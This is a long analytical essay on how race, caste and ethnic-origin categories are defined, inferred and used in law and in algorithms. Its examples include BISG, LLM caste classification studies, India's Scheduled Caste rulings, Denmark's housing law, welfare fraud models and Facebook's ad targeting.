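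A method can count each group accurately and still mismeasure the gap between them. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of more than five million patients at over 1,000 American medical practices. Many practices recorded a patient's race only after several visits, so the researchers could compare early estimates of health disparities with later ones based on fuller records. BIFSG predicted individual patients' race fairly accurately, but it did not significantly reduce the errors in the estimated disparities across the health outcomes studied.

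*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes sceptics who criticise the racial categories themselves and worry that companies will make small adjustments to algorithms when larger changes are needed. Better statistics can't answer the objection to the categories, because even a perfect estimate would still place people in the same six groups.

Inferring race seems easiest to justify when it is used to decide where to investigate. A large gap that persists under several methods gives an auditor good reason to examine individual files or ask a sample of customers about their race. Inference is harder to justify when a regulator uses a single estimate to set a penalty or a pass mark.

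### If the census stopped publishing race tables

If the proposal to drop race from the 2030 census takes effect, auditors could keep using BISG with the old tables, as LinkedIn does with those from 2010. But the estimates would gradually become less accurate as people move and immigration changes which races share a surname. Without a new count, auditors would also find it harder to measure how much accuracy had been lost.

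The surname table may be the easier one to replace. Chasalow and colleagues replace it with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate, and a program that recognises similar names. Tested on American voter files, their method was about as accurate as ordinary BISG. In its main form, it still requires data on each group's share of the residents in each area. For example, Lee is on their list of Asian names, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black, and a program using only the list would count many of them as Asian.

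They also offer a version that works without detailed local figures, but it requires better lists of names. The Census Bureau's yearly survey could supply some local figures, though they would be less reliable than those from a full count. Voter registers that record race would still allow checks in states such as Florida and North Carolina, but only for registered voters.

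## What happens when a legal status is itself the label?

The American list of races came with a warning that it should not be used to decide who could take part in a federal programme, but India's lists exist to decide who is eligible for government programmes. Indian law sorts citizens into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes (OBC) and everyone else, usually called the General category. The first three can claim reserved university places and government jobs, and the first two also have reserved seats in parliament. A researcher who asks a language model to guess someone's category can check the guess against that person's legal category.

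In daily life, caste mostly means *jati*, one of several thousand named communities that people are born into and usually marry within. The legal categories are lists of these communities. Many people from castes once treated as untouchable call themselves "Dalit", whatever their legal status.

### From colonial schedules to the lists of 1950

In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that the British did not invent caste, but that colonial surveys turned a hierarchy that varied from place to place into a classification officials could apply across the country. The first census of India, in 1871–72, asked about caste. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank castes by social standing, and caste associations petitioned for higher ranks.

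The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let provincial governments in British India declare a whole community criminal, after which officials registered its members and restricted their movements. India repealed the system in 1952, and the communities became known as "denotified". Tamil Nadu now uses "Denotified Communities" as a category for people who can claim benefits, which helps some descendants of the registered families get jobs.

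The Scheduled Castes category began with a dispute over seats in provincial legislatures. In 1932 Mohandas Gandhi and the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar agreed that some seats should be reserved for the "depressed classes", so officials had to decide who belonged to these classes. J. H. Hutton, who ran the 1931 census, had proposed tests such as whether Brahmin priests would serve a caste and whether its members could enter temples or use public wells. The Government of India Act of 1935 renamed the group "scheduled castes", and a 1936 order listed the castes by province.

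The constitution of 1950 kept this method. The president lists the castes for each state, and only parliament can change the list afterwards. An applicant has to show that she belongs to a caste on the list, and Hutton's questions about wells and temples no longer matter to her application.

She also has to have the right religion.

| Year | Who could belong to a listed caste in law |
|---|---|
| 1936 | Anyone except Indian Christians and, in Bengal, Buddhists and followers of tribal religions |
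| 1950 | Hindus, and Sikhs from four castes in the Punjab region |
| 1956 | Hindus and Sikhs |
| 1990 | Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists |

Scheduled Tribe status has no religious condition, so a member of a listed tribe who becomes a Christian keeps it. Baptism can end Scheduled Caste status, which provides rights, whereas in colonial Virginia it did not free anyone from a status that took rights away.

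### What converts lost in court in 2026

On 24 March 2026 India's Supreme Court held that a man who had converted to Christianity and served as a pastor for more than a decade no longer belonged to a Scheduled Caste. He had brought a criminal complaint under a law that punishes offences against members of Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and the court held that he could not use that law. In July the court refused to review the decision, according to Prokerala's *SC dismisses review plea against ruling denying SC status to practising Christian* (2026).

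*Religious Conversion And Question Of Scheduled Caste Entitlements* (Farooque, 2026) describes a second case, that of Sameer Ahamed, a Dalit convert to Islam in Tamil Nadu. A local revenue official refused him a certificate as a Muslim Labbai, a community that the state counts as backward. In 2024 the state ordered officials to treat converts from several disadvantaged categories as Backward Class Muslims. The Madras High Court struck the order down, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed.

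The judges reasoned that backwardness in the Hindu social order "cannot by itself be carried forward" into another religion. Choudhury's *Person who converts from Hinduism to Islam can't claim Backward Class Muslim* reports that they also said a convert who returned to Hinduism would not automatically recover the old status. A Dalit who becomes a Muslim in Tamil Nadu can therefore lose one protected category without gaining the other, even if their new neighbours belong to the second category.

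Shekhar and Sridhar (2026), in *Exclusion of Dalit converts from Scheduled Caste status revives constitutional dilemma*, ask whether the law can stop protecting a victim of caste discrimination because that person has changed religion. The court's rule makes most sense if caste disadvantage ends at conversion. Singh and colleagues cite evidence against this, research that finds caste among South Asian Muslims and Christians too. But the court was applying a clearly worded order, and changing it is parliament's job.

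In 2022 the government appointed a commission, led by the former chief justice K. G. Balakrishnan, to study whether more converts should qualify. Andhrajyothy's *వచ్చే వారమే నివేదిక* ("Report next week", 2026) reported in June that the commission was about to deliver its findings. The religious condition was still in force at the time of the October ruling.

### Counting castes without a list

Since independence, the national census has counted Scheduled Castes and Tribes but no other castes. The census now under way will be the first since 1931 to record everyone's caste (Kumar, *Caste returns to census after 1931*, 2026). Enumerators were due to visit snow-bound areas in September 2026 and will cover the rest of the country in 2027. The form asks separately whether a person belongs to a Scheduled Caste or Tribe and what their caste is (The Pioneer, *Census 2027 to collect caste details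 for first time*, 2026). A Dalit Christian, whom the law excludes from the Scheduled Castes, could presumably still name her caste in the second answer.

Enumerators write down whatever caste people tell them. In *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026), the former chief statistician Pronab Sen objects that a 2011 survey did the same and that nobody could sort the answers into meaningful groups. He would have offered only four options: SC, ST, OBC and Others. Sen puts the number of castes and sub-castes at over four million, while a study of caste in AI-written stories gives a figure of over 3,000. Most of the difference presumably comes from variant spellings, surnames and clan names.

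Sen's form would be easy to tabulate, but it would rely on people knowing their legal category, and it would hide differences within each one. With open answers, officials decide afterwards which caste names count as the same caste and which belong on an OBC list. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, expects OBC and General groups to stay invisible in the results, although the government revived the count to make them visible. Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, wants a law that specifies why, when and how the state collects caste data, and who may use them.

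### Guessing a legal category from a name

Two papers from 2026 test whether language models can infer caste from names. They share an author and much of their data, so the second is closer to a revision than an independent test. In the January paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave five models the names of 130 members of India's parliament elected in 2024 from seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Tribes. Only people from the relevant group can hold these seats, so Dasanaike calls the data "legally verified ground truth". Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 99.2 percent right (129 of 130), GPT-4o 91.5 percent and DeepSeek v3.2 65.4 percent.

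In October, Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, repeated the test with 131 members and some newer models. Both papers also include a harder task with all four legal categories, using elected village heads in Rajasthan and land records in Bihar. The January paper describes these samples as 300 names each, 75 from every category. The October results were:

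| Model | SC or ST, members of parliament | Four categories, Bihar | Four categories, Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 99.2% | 75.3% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 83.2% | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 82.4% | 51.7% | 27.3% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 80.2% | 58.7% | 39.7% |
| Giving everyone the same answer | 64% at best | 25% | 25% |

The 99.2 percent should be discounted somewhat. The October paper says that Gemini did this "from names alone", but the prompt also included each member's state and the fact that the person was in parliament. In Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, every reserved parliamentary seat is for Scheduled Castes, so the state is enough to answer. The model's training data may also have included information about these politicians. Dasanaike raises that possibility for American local officials, and members of a national parliament are better known.

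The test also included nobody from outside the two groups. It therefore doesn't show whether a model that can tell a Dalit politician from a tribal one can also tell either from the rest of the population, which most uses would require.

Every model was less accurate on the four-way task in Rajasthan than in Bihar. Gemini's accuracy was almost 18 points lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 300 names in each sample its margins of error are about 5 and 6 points. Dasanaike attributes the difference to the caste surnames that names in Bihar often include. Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh are well-known Scheduled Caste names there, and Gemini identified 93.3 percent of the Scheduled Caste landowners. Names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent markers, and Gemini identified 56 percent of the Scheduled Caste village heads there.

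That fits the pattern across categories, because Gemini did about equally well on Scheduled Tribes in both states (66.7 and 68 percent). It also fits the results of a test on Lebanese voters, whose sect is on the electoral roll. Gemini correctly classified 97.2 percent of the Armenian Orthodox, who have distinctive names, but only 34.2 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

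But the reference labels also differ. The village heads have an official category, while the land records give a jati, which somebody must look up on a list. This difference could explain some of the drop, and a test of the names alone would need the same kind of label in both states.

Testing a model on equal numbers of people from each category can also overstate its accuracy. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 97.3 percent of the Scheduled Tribe members in both states but did badly on everyone else, apparently because it answered "Scheduled Tribe" far too often. Bihar's 2023 caste survey put Scheduled Tribes at under 2 percent of the state's population, Scheduled Castes at about 20 percent, backward classes at 63 percent and the rest at 16 percent. Weighting the model's results by those shares cuts its accuracy in Bihar from 51.7 percent to about 31 percent. Gemini's accuracy barely changes, at about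 74 percent.

The American results in these papers are more reliable, because voters reported their own race and few are public figures. On balanced samples, Gemini classified 83.8 percent of voters correctly in Florida and 83.5 percent in North Carolina. In the January paper, it was about 15 percentage points more accurate than BISG, a formula that uses surname and address. The October paper also gave BISG first and middle names, which the language model had too, and the lead shrank to between 5 and 6 points.

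### Caste in generated stories

A model can also favour some castes when nobody asks it to classify anyone. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked for the characters' caste. They used central and state government lists to sort each caste name into one of the four legal categories, then compared each category's total with its population share.

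General castes dominated the stories. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 points in Odisha. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced this imbalance in some states and overcorrected it in others. In Odisha, 18.2 percent of the caste names were apparently invented.

Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect. If 60 percent of the weddings in the training text involved General castes, a model that always chose the most likely option would write only about General-caste weddings. More varied training text would not fix that unless it changed which group was most common. The researchers had no access to the training data, so this remains a conjecture.

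The weddings produced an odder result. Marriages between the broad caste groups are rare in India but were common in the stories. If a writer chose the bride's and groom's groups independently, the chance of a mixed couple would be:

P(mixed) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the population. With three groups of 20, 50 and 30 percent, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21, or 62 percent. The rates in the stories were close to what it predicts for each state, which suggests that the caste labels GPT-4 Turbo gave to characters did little to reflect how caste limits whom people marry.

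The population shares are a weak point. Seth and colleagues cite the 2011 census for OBC shares, but that census counted only Scheduled Castes and Tribes, so the OBC and General figures must be estimates from another source. An error in them could hardly explain a gap of 54 points, but it could affect the finding that some prompts brought Rajasthan's stories close to the state's real proportions.

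In their national figures, Scheduled Castes make up 25 percent of Indians, while the 2011 census counted 16.6 percent. The higher figure matches a Pew Research Center survey that let people of any religion say they belonged to a Scheduled Caste, whereas the census applied the religious condition. Converts can account for only part of the difference. A model could match one of these figures and be well off the other.

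### A relation or a fixed list?

Singh and colleagues object to treating caste as a list. They see it as a relation in which people are constantly measured against one another, so a person's standing depends on who else is present and what they are doing together. Their study, presented in June 2026, used 16 names, some typical of upper castes, some of lower castes, some found in both, and some without a surname. They had a Gemini image model show each person alone and with each of the others in six settings, such as eating, working and praying, which produced 1,536 images.

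Some images repeated familiar stereotypes. The model showed a woman with an upper-caste name smiling on a clean street full of flowers, and a man with a lower-caste name sweeping a dirty one. In another picture, a banner behind him read "Bhangi Colony", after a caste that others have long forced to clean latrines. The model also showed people without surnames doing caste-linked work, such as pottery or fishing. A classifier that relied on surnames could have inferred little about their caste, but the image model still placed them in the hierarchy.

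The pairs are the best evidence for a relation. When the researchers asked for two people praying with one of them leading, some pairs appeared in a large temple. Others, which included a person with a lower-caste name, appeared at a small village or street shrine. A test of each name separately would miss this kind of change.

However, the researchers interpreted the pictures themselves and report striking examples rather than counts. They also made only one image for each combination, so it is hard to tell a pattern from an accident. Their data would allow a stricter test, because each name appears in 180 of the paired images, with 15 different partners. Coders who did not know the names could record how the same person's clothes, work and surroundings changed with the partner's caste.

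The study also relies on categories, since the researchers had to sort the names into upper, lower and ambiguous before they could see any pattern. Their argument is more persuasive as a case for testing other things alongside categories than for abandoning categories.

### Accurate according to which list?

The Dhobi, traditionally washermen, are a Scheduled Caste in Bihar but an Other Backward Class in Maharashtra. If a model labels three Dhobis "Scheduled Caste", the label is wrong for any of them from Maharashtra.

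| Person | Legal position | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu in Bihar | Scheduled Caste | Right |
| Hindu in Maharashtra | Other Backward Class | Wrong |
| Christian in Bihar | Not a Scheduled Caste | Wrong |

The model may have identified the caste correctly in all three cases. To get the legal category right, it would also need the state's current list and the person's religion, and a name may not reveal a conversion. The prompts for the four-way task gave a name and a district but no religion. Seth and colleagues matched caste names to the lists for the right state. But they coded religion in one half of the stories and caste in the other, so they did not apply the religious condition to individual characters.

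The members of parliament are an unusual reference group because the law lets a candidate for a seat reserved for Scheduled Castes qualify through another state's list. "Scheduled Caste" therefore covers more people in a parliamentary election than in a village election. Everyone in the test had also met the religious condition, so Gemini's score of 99.2 percent doesn't show how it would classify Dalit Christians.

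Whether a label must match the legal status depends on what the label is for. A university that reserves places for Scheduled Castes needs to know an applicant's legal status, and it should ask for a certificate rather than guess from a name. Legal status may matter less to an auditor looking for discrimination, because an employer who dislikes a surname is unlikely to check the applicant's religion first.

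Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 applicants with Dalit surnames and 60 of 100 other applicants, a gap of 30 percentage points. Ten of the Dalit applicants are Christians, and three of those ten were hired. An auditor who follows the legal list, which excludes Christians, would move all ten to the other group. The hiring rates would then be 27 of 90 (30 percent) and 63 of 110 (57 percent), and the gap would shrink to 27 points. The comparison group, which is supposed to be free of caste discrimination, would also include ten people who may have suffered it.

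## When does a rule or model that never names race still sort people by it?

Unlike Indian law, which names the castes it protects, Danish housing law names no race or ethnic group. But since 2018 it has treated neighbourhoods differently according to how many "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries" live in them.

The class comes from Statistics Denmark's population statistics, which divide people of foreign origin into Western and non-Western. The Western countries are the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, five European microstates, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Every other country is non-Western, including Japan, Argentina and Ukraine.

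Under the definitions given in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a person born abroad is an "immigrant" unless at least one parent was both born in Denmark and a Danish national. A person born in Denmark can be a "descendant" if neither parent meets both conditions.

| Person | Class |
|---|---|
| Man born in Ankara to Turkish parents, now a Danish citizen | Non-Western immigrant |
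| His daughter, a Danish citizen born in Copenhagen, whose mother was also born in Ankara | Non-Western descendant |
| The daughter's son, if both his parents were born in Denmark and are only Danish nationals | Neither |
| The same son, if both his parents also kept Turkish nationality | Non-Western descendant |
| Woman born in Tokyo to Japanese parents | Non-Western immigrant |
| Woman born in Auckland to New Zealand parents | Western immigrant |

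This classification is coarse even for statistical use. In 2020 the immigration ministry began to report separately on people from the Middle East, North Africa, Pakistan and Turkey, because the broader category hid large differences in employment and crime.

### From a statistic to an eviction notice

MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) explains how Denmark's law uses the category "non-Western". A public housing area with at least 1,000 residents counts as disadvantaged if it meets two of four criteria, on unemployment, income, education and crime. A disadvantaged area where more than half the residents are non-Western is classed as a "parallel society". After five years in a row on that list, it becomes a "transformation area", and its landlord must cut family public housing to at most 40 percent of the homes by 2030. The landlord can sell flats, demolish them or convert them to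 other uses.

Suppose two Danish housing estates have 1,200 residents each and the same levels of unemployment, income, schooling and crime. One has 620 non-Western residents (52 percent) and the other has 580 (48 percent). If nothing changes for five years, the law requires only the first to reduce its amount of family housing. A tenant there whose family has always lived in Denmark can lose her home too, because the law classifies the whole neighbourhood.

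The government stopped using the word "ghetto" for these areas in 2021, but it kept the test of origin.

Tenants in Mjølnerparken, in Copenhagen, and Ringparken, in the town of Slagelse, challenged the loss of their leases as ethnic discrimination. The Eastern High Court asked the EU's top court how to interpret the directive that forbids such discrimination. In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to that court, concluded that the Danish law discriminated directly. The judges were more cautious, and their ruling of 18 December 2025, in case C-417/23, set out how to decide the question and returned it to Denmark.

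The judges held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background, and that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough alone. But a criterion can still be tied to ethnic origin when it covers several ethnic groups, and a court may consult the legislators' preparatory documents. According to the summary of the ruling in the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU*, the Danish test combines nationality and birthplace in a way that may, in context, distinguish people by ethnicity.

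The Danish court therefore had to determine whether the legislators had used the 50 percent test to pick out areas by ethnic origin, and whether residents of those areas were worse off as a result. If both were true, the law would discriminate directly. The EU judges thought that residents could count as worse off if they faced a higher risk of losing their homes than people in equally poor areas below the threshold.

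Even if the law did not discriminate directly, it could still discriminate indirectly if its neutral wording put some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. Denmark could defend this by showing that the law served a legitimate aim, such as social cohesion, in a proportionate way. But the judges noted that if breaking up poor estates promotes cohesion, a consistent law might be expected to break up those with mostly Danish residents too.

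### What the Danish courts did next

The ministry said the case would go back to the Eastern High Court, according to DW. That court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. But on 23 November 2026, the Danish Supreme Court decided seven similar cases that it had paused to wait for the EU ruling.

They came from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør that had been on the government's list since 2018. Its landlord, Boliggården, wanted the estate off the list before the stricter rules applied. In January 2020 the landlord gave notice to the tenants of seven stairwells, 96 households by most accounts. It planned to rebuild the flats, mainly for working people over 50. The estate left the list in December 2021 because it then had fewer than 1,000 residents (Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026)). The tenants said Boliggården had chosen stairwells with many non-Western residents, but Boliggården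 denied this.

The Supreme Court ruled for the landlord, Boliggården. It held that using the non-Western criterion in the housing act was neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination (Højesteret, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet*, 2026). According to the Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, the judges considered the criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. They reasoned that even if Boliggården had aimed to bring the non-Western share down to half, that would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion was lawful. They also saw no evidence that particular ethnic groups had been disadvantaged.

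Tenants' campaigners also objected to the judgment's point that the landlord had never held information on its tenants' nationality or ethnicity (Larsen 2026, in *Almen Modstand*). That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the landlord picked out individuals, but a weaker one to the charge against the law, because the state had already counted the residents by origin and the landlord was reacting to that count.

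The Supreme Court could rely on the EU court's statement that birthplace and nationality do not settle a person's ethnicity. But the EU court also said that a criterion is not neutral just because it covers many ethnic groups, and it is harder to see how the Supreme Court dealt with that. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told Reuters that the EU ruling left Danish courts some leeway and that they were taking full advantage of it. Nøjsomhed also differs from the pending Mjølnerparken and Ringparken cases in a way that could matter, because its landlord acted to keep the estate from becoming a transformation area, while the law required the other landlords to act.

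### Foreign ties as a sign of fraud

Welfare agencies have used similar facts about people to decide whom to investigate. Udbetaling Danmark, which pays most Danish pensions, family benefits and housing support, runs up to 60 models to find possible fraud, according to Amnesty International's November 2024 report *Coded Injustice*. One, "Model Abroad", flags people for investigation if they have medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Another, "Really Single", flags unusual living arrangements among people who claim benefits as single. Amnesty argued that this puts migrants under more suspicion because they are more likely to live in households that look unusual to a Danish official.

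The agency replied that its data matching has a legal basis, and that citizenship, which some of its models use, is not sensitive personal data. Amnesty answered that citizenship can reveal a person's ethnicity or migration status. The agency gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused full access to its code and data. Amnesty could therefore show which inputs the models used, but not how many more migrants they selected or how often they flagged people wrongly.

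The Dutch tax administration used a model to assign risk scores to parents' applications for childcare allowance. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An official manually checked high-scoring applications, but Amnesty's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official was not told what had raised the score.

For years the administration also demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model did not select all of them, since officials also investigated whole groups of families who used the same childcare agency. The harsh repayment rule also applied to Dutch nationals.

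The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in December 2021. It found that the administration did not need nationality data for its risk scores or for tracing organised fraud, and that using it for these purposes was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the administration still held the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The administration stopped using nationality in the risk scores in October 2018 and later removed the second nationalities. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration in connection with a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

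### Why deleting the column is not enough

Removing nationality from the Dutch model was an obvious fix. Engineers often remove race from models too, an approach that *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls "fairness through blindness". It works only if the remaining data doesn't carry the same information.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, 2,000 in a minority group and 8,000 in the majority, and 5 percent of each group claim too much. The agency leaves group out of its model's data but includes whether a person has foreign ties, meaning regular travel or payments abroad. Seventy percent of the minority have such ties, compared with 5 percent of the majority. The past cases in the data come from inspectors who checked a random half of the minority and a random tenth of the majority.

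| | Recorded overclaims, people with foreign ties | Recorded overclaims, people without |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) | 15 of 600 (2.5%) |
| Majority | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 38 of 7,600 (0.5%) |
| Everyone | 37 of 1,800 (2.1%) | 53 of 8,200 (0.6%) |

The model can use only the bottom row, where people with foreign ties are more than three times as likely to have a recorded overclaim, so it learns to treat ties as a warning sign. Ties don't actually predict overclaiming, because 5 percent of people overclaim with or without them. The pattern the model learned reflects whom the inspectors used to check. If the agency now investigates everyone with foreign ties, 1,400 of those 1,800 people (78 percent) will be from a group that makes up a fifth of claimants. Their cases will then go into the records that train the next model.

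An engineer who had the group labels could have seen the problem, because the two rates are the same within each group. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* examines two technical remedies, one of which is based on this idea. The engineer trains the model with race included, so that it compares people with others of the same group, then gives everyone the same value for race when scoring new cases. In this example, the model would give foreign ties no weight. But the agency would need to hold the group labels it had deleted to make the model fair.

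### Who decides what counts as a proxy?

Most people would suspect that foreign ties can stand in for race. Online purchases and location data are less obvious proxies, but they may track race more closely than a postcode does. When a model has hundreds of inputs, almost all of them correlate with race a little, so someone has to decide how much correlation is too much.

Law professor Fanna Gamal argues in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (April 2026) that no measurement can settle when a rule that never names race still sorts people by it. American courts ask whether a variable is so close to race that using it amounts to using race, and they also ask whether it produces racial gaps larger than the law tolerates. In her account, judges move between these two different questions and give unpredictable answers. They have called ancestry and geographical location proxies for race, but not pending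 criminal charges or hairstyles that mostly Black people wear.

In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Hawaii rule that let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of a state agency that managed funds for them. The state defined Hawaiians as descendants of people living on the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Harold Rice, a rancher from a family long settled in Hawaii, had no such ancestor. The state argued that the definition was not racial, partly because it left out Polynesians whose ancestors came from elsewhere. Justice Kennedy disagreed. "Ancestry can be a proxy for race," he wrote. "It is that proxy here." He added that a class does not become neutral merely because it leaves out some members of a race.

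In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Defenders of such policies pointed to laws that Congress passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen", or formerly enslaved people. They argued that the Constitution's equality clause could hardly forbid laws to help Black people if the generation that wrote it had passed such laws. Justice Thomas replied that "freedmen" was "a formally race-neutral category" and at most an underinclusive proxy for race, since not every Black American had been a slave.

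Thomas had joined Kennedy's 2000 opinion, which said that leaving out some members of a race did not make a category race-neutral. In 2023, he counted a similar omission toward neutrality. The cases differ because freedmen had been enslaved themselves, while Hawaii's voters qualified through ancestors they had never met. That difference might justify different results, but deciding whether it does requires a judgment about which kinds of history a law may take into account. Almost all freedmen were Black, and that overlap between the category and the race cannot settle the question.

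Gamal objects that programmers now make such judgments and, unlike judges, don't have to give reasons. She also thinks a model can create new classes of people from online data about them, and expose those classes to better or worse treatment. "People with foreign ties" would be a modest example.

She also objects that the remedy described above requires engineers to separate race from its proxies, though officials have long used ancestry, birthplace, language and religion to decide what race someone is. The Danish class is defined only by birthplace and the parents' origins, so removing them leaves nothing. The other remedy is to limit the gap in the results, whatever the inputs, but someone must still choose the limit. In the benefits example, they would have to decide whether the minority should make up 20 percent of investigations or 30. An engineer who accepts a gap on the grounds that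 the groups differ may be building a false belief about race into the model.

This seems right about the final decision, but it may understate the value of the measurements. An agency can see from a table like the one above that this variable is useless for finding overclaims, though it can't determine from the table which variables are racial. The judges in most of Gamal's cases had no comparable measurements.

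### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

Sometimes a company sells a proxy for race. In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and excluded users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved it within fifteen minutes. Since 1968, American law has banned housing advertisements that show a racial preference.

Facebook inferred its users' ethnic affinity from the pages and posts they engaged with, without asking their race. It said that this affinity was not the same as ethnicity, and for an individual the two could differ, since anybody can like a page. But the difference mattered little to an advertiser who wanted to keep Black tenants away, because the category only had to be right most of the time.

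The company took years to withdraw it:

| Year | What Facebook changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Renamed the categories "multicultural affinity" and promised to block them in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit | In November 2017 ProPublica could still buy rental advertisements that excluded African Americans |
| 2019 | Agreed with civil rights groups to end targeting by age, gender and postcode in those advertisements | A tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers |
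| 2020 | Removed the affinity categories from all advertising | Interests such as "African-American culture", which the news site The Markup found in 2021 |
| 2022 | Removed interests that referred to race or ethnicity | The program that chooses which eligible users see an advertisement |

Facebook removed age, gender and some other inputs from the similarity tool when advertisers used it for housing, jobs or credit. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the original and altered versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They gave both versions lists of people deliberately skewed by gender, age, race or politics, and both produced audiences with a similar skew, the same pattern as in the benefits example.

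Facebook's program for delivering advertisements could sort people by race without any instruction from the advertiser, because it predicted who would respond to each one. In a 2019 study, Muhammad Ali and colleagues ran job advertisements with identical targeting and budgets. Those for taxi companies reached an audience that was about 75 percent Black, and those for lumber work reached one that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male.

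In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the most the housing law then allowed, and agreed to stop using the similarity tool for housing ads. It also had to build a system to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the estimated racial makeup of the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10 percent for 81 percent of these ads.

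Meta does not record race, so the system estimates it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which introduces errors. Meta had previously sold guesses about ethnicity to advertisers, but it makes these estimates to check itself.

### When a correlated variable may be fair to use

Many economists and some lawyers object that correlation with race proves very little. Income correlates with race in the United States, but a lender that ignored income would approve people who could not repay, which would hurt the borrowers too. American discrimination law has long allowed for this argument. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an employer's diploma requirement because it excluded more Black applicants and had no proven connection to the work. The ruling implies that a requirement with such a connection could stand. In April 2025,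 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results alone.

Suppose, in the objectors' favor, that foreign ties in the benefits example do predict overclaiming, perhaps because some people keep collecting a benefit after moving abroad. In both groups, 10 percent of people with ties overclaim and 4 percent of people without them do. Investigating all 1,800 people with ties would uncover 180 overclaims, compared with about 91 from the same number of random checks. Adding race to the training data would correct for whom the inspectors used to check and so reduce the weight on foreign ties. Some weight would remain, because within either group people with ties are two and a half times as likely to overclaim as people without them. An agency with few inspectors has a good reason to use that information.

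But 1,620 of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong. They include 69 percent of the minority's honest claimants and 5 percent of the majority's, so the burden is very unequal even though the variable is accurate.

Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on what an investigation involves. An honest claimant can answer a letter asking for proof of address in an hour or so, but in the Netherlands a family could lose its home because of an investigation. It also depends on whether the agency could use a better measure. The EU court told the Danish judges to ask whether a less harmful one would serve the same purpose, and in this case one might. If the worry is that people have moved away, a record of how long a claimant has been out of the country is more relevant than payments to relatives abroad, and using it would clear most of those who merely have family there.

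## Should AI developers keep, refine or drop racial categories?

In the benefits example, an engineer needed group labels to see that foreign ties were useless for finding overclaims. Benthall and Haynes think developers face a dilemma, because a system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality around it, but one that records race helps to preserve categories that people created to rank one another. Developers and governments have four main options: keep the official categories, record race in more detail, let an algorithm look for groups, or stop recording race.

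### Keep the official categories

The case for keeping the official list is that discrimination mostly follows it. A landlord who turns away Black tenants probably doesn't ask whether their families came from Ghana or Georgia, and a court will look for a gap between legally protected groups. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. A five-group measure based on self-reports explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others did, although the results differed somewhat by measure.

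Official categories also make results comparable. About 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans died of heart disease in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Dividing each count by that group's census total shows that Black Americans died of it at a rate 21 percent higher, which the counts alone don't show. An auditor who invents new groups can't calculate such rates, because there are no census totals for those groups.

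Engineers also get this option by default when they download a dataset. Its main drawback is that coarse groups hide people, as they hid Brazilians in the Boston hospital's records. Comparability is also weaker than it looks, because the White House budget office has repeatedly postponed the deadlines for agencies' plans to adopt the 2024 list. For some years, Egyptian Americans will probably be counted as white in some federal data and as Middle Eastern in the rest.

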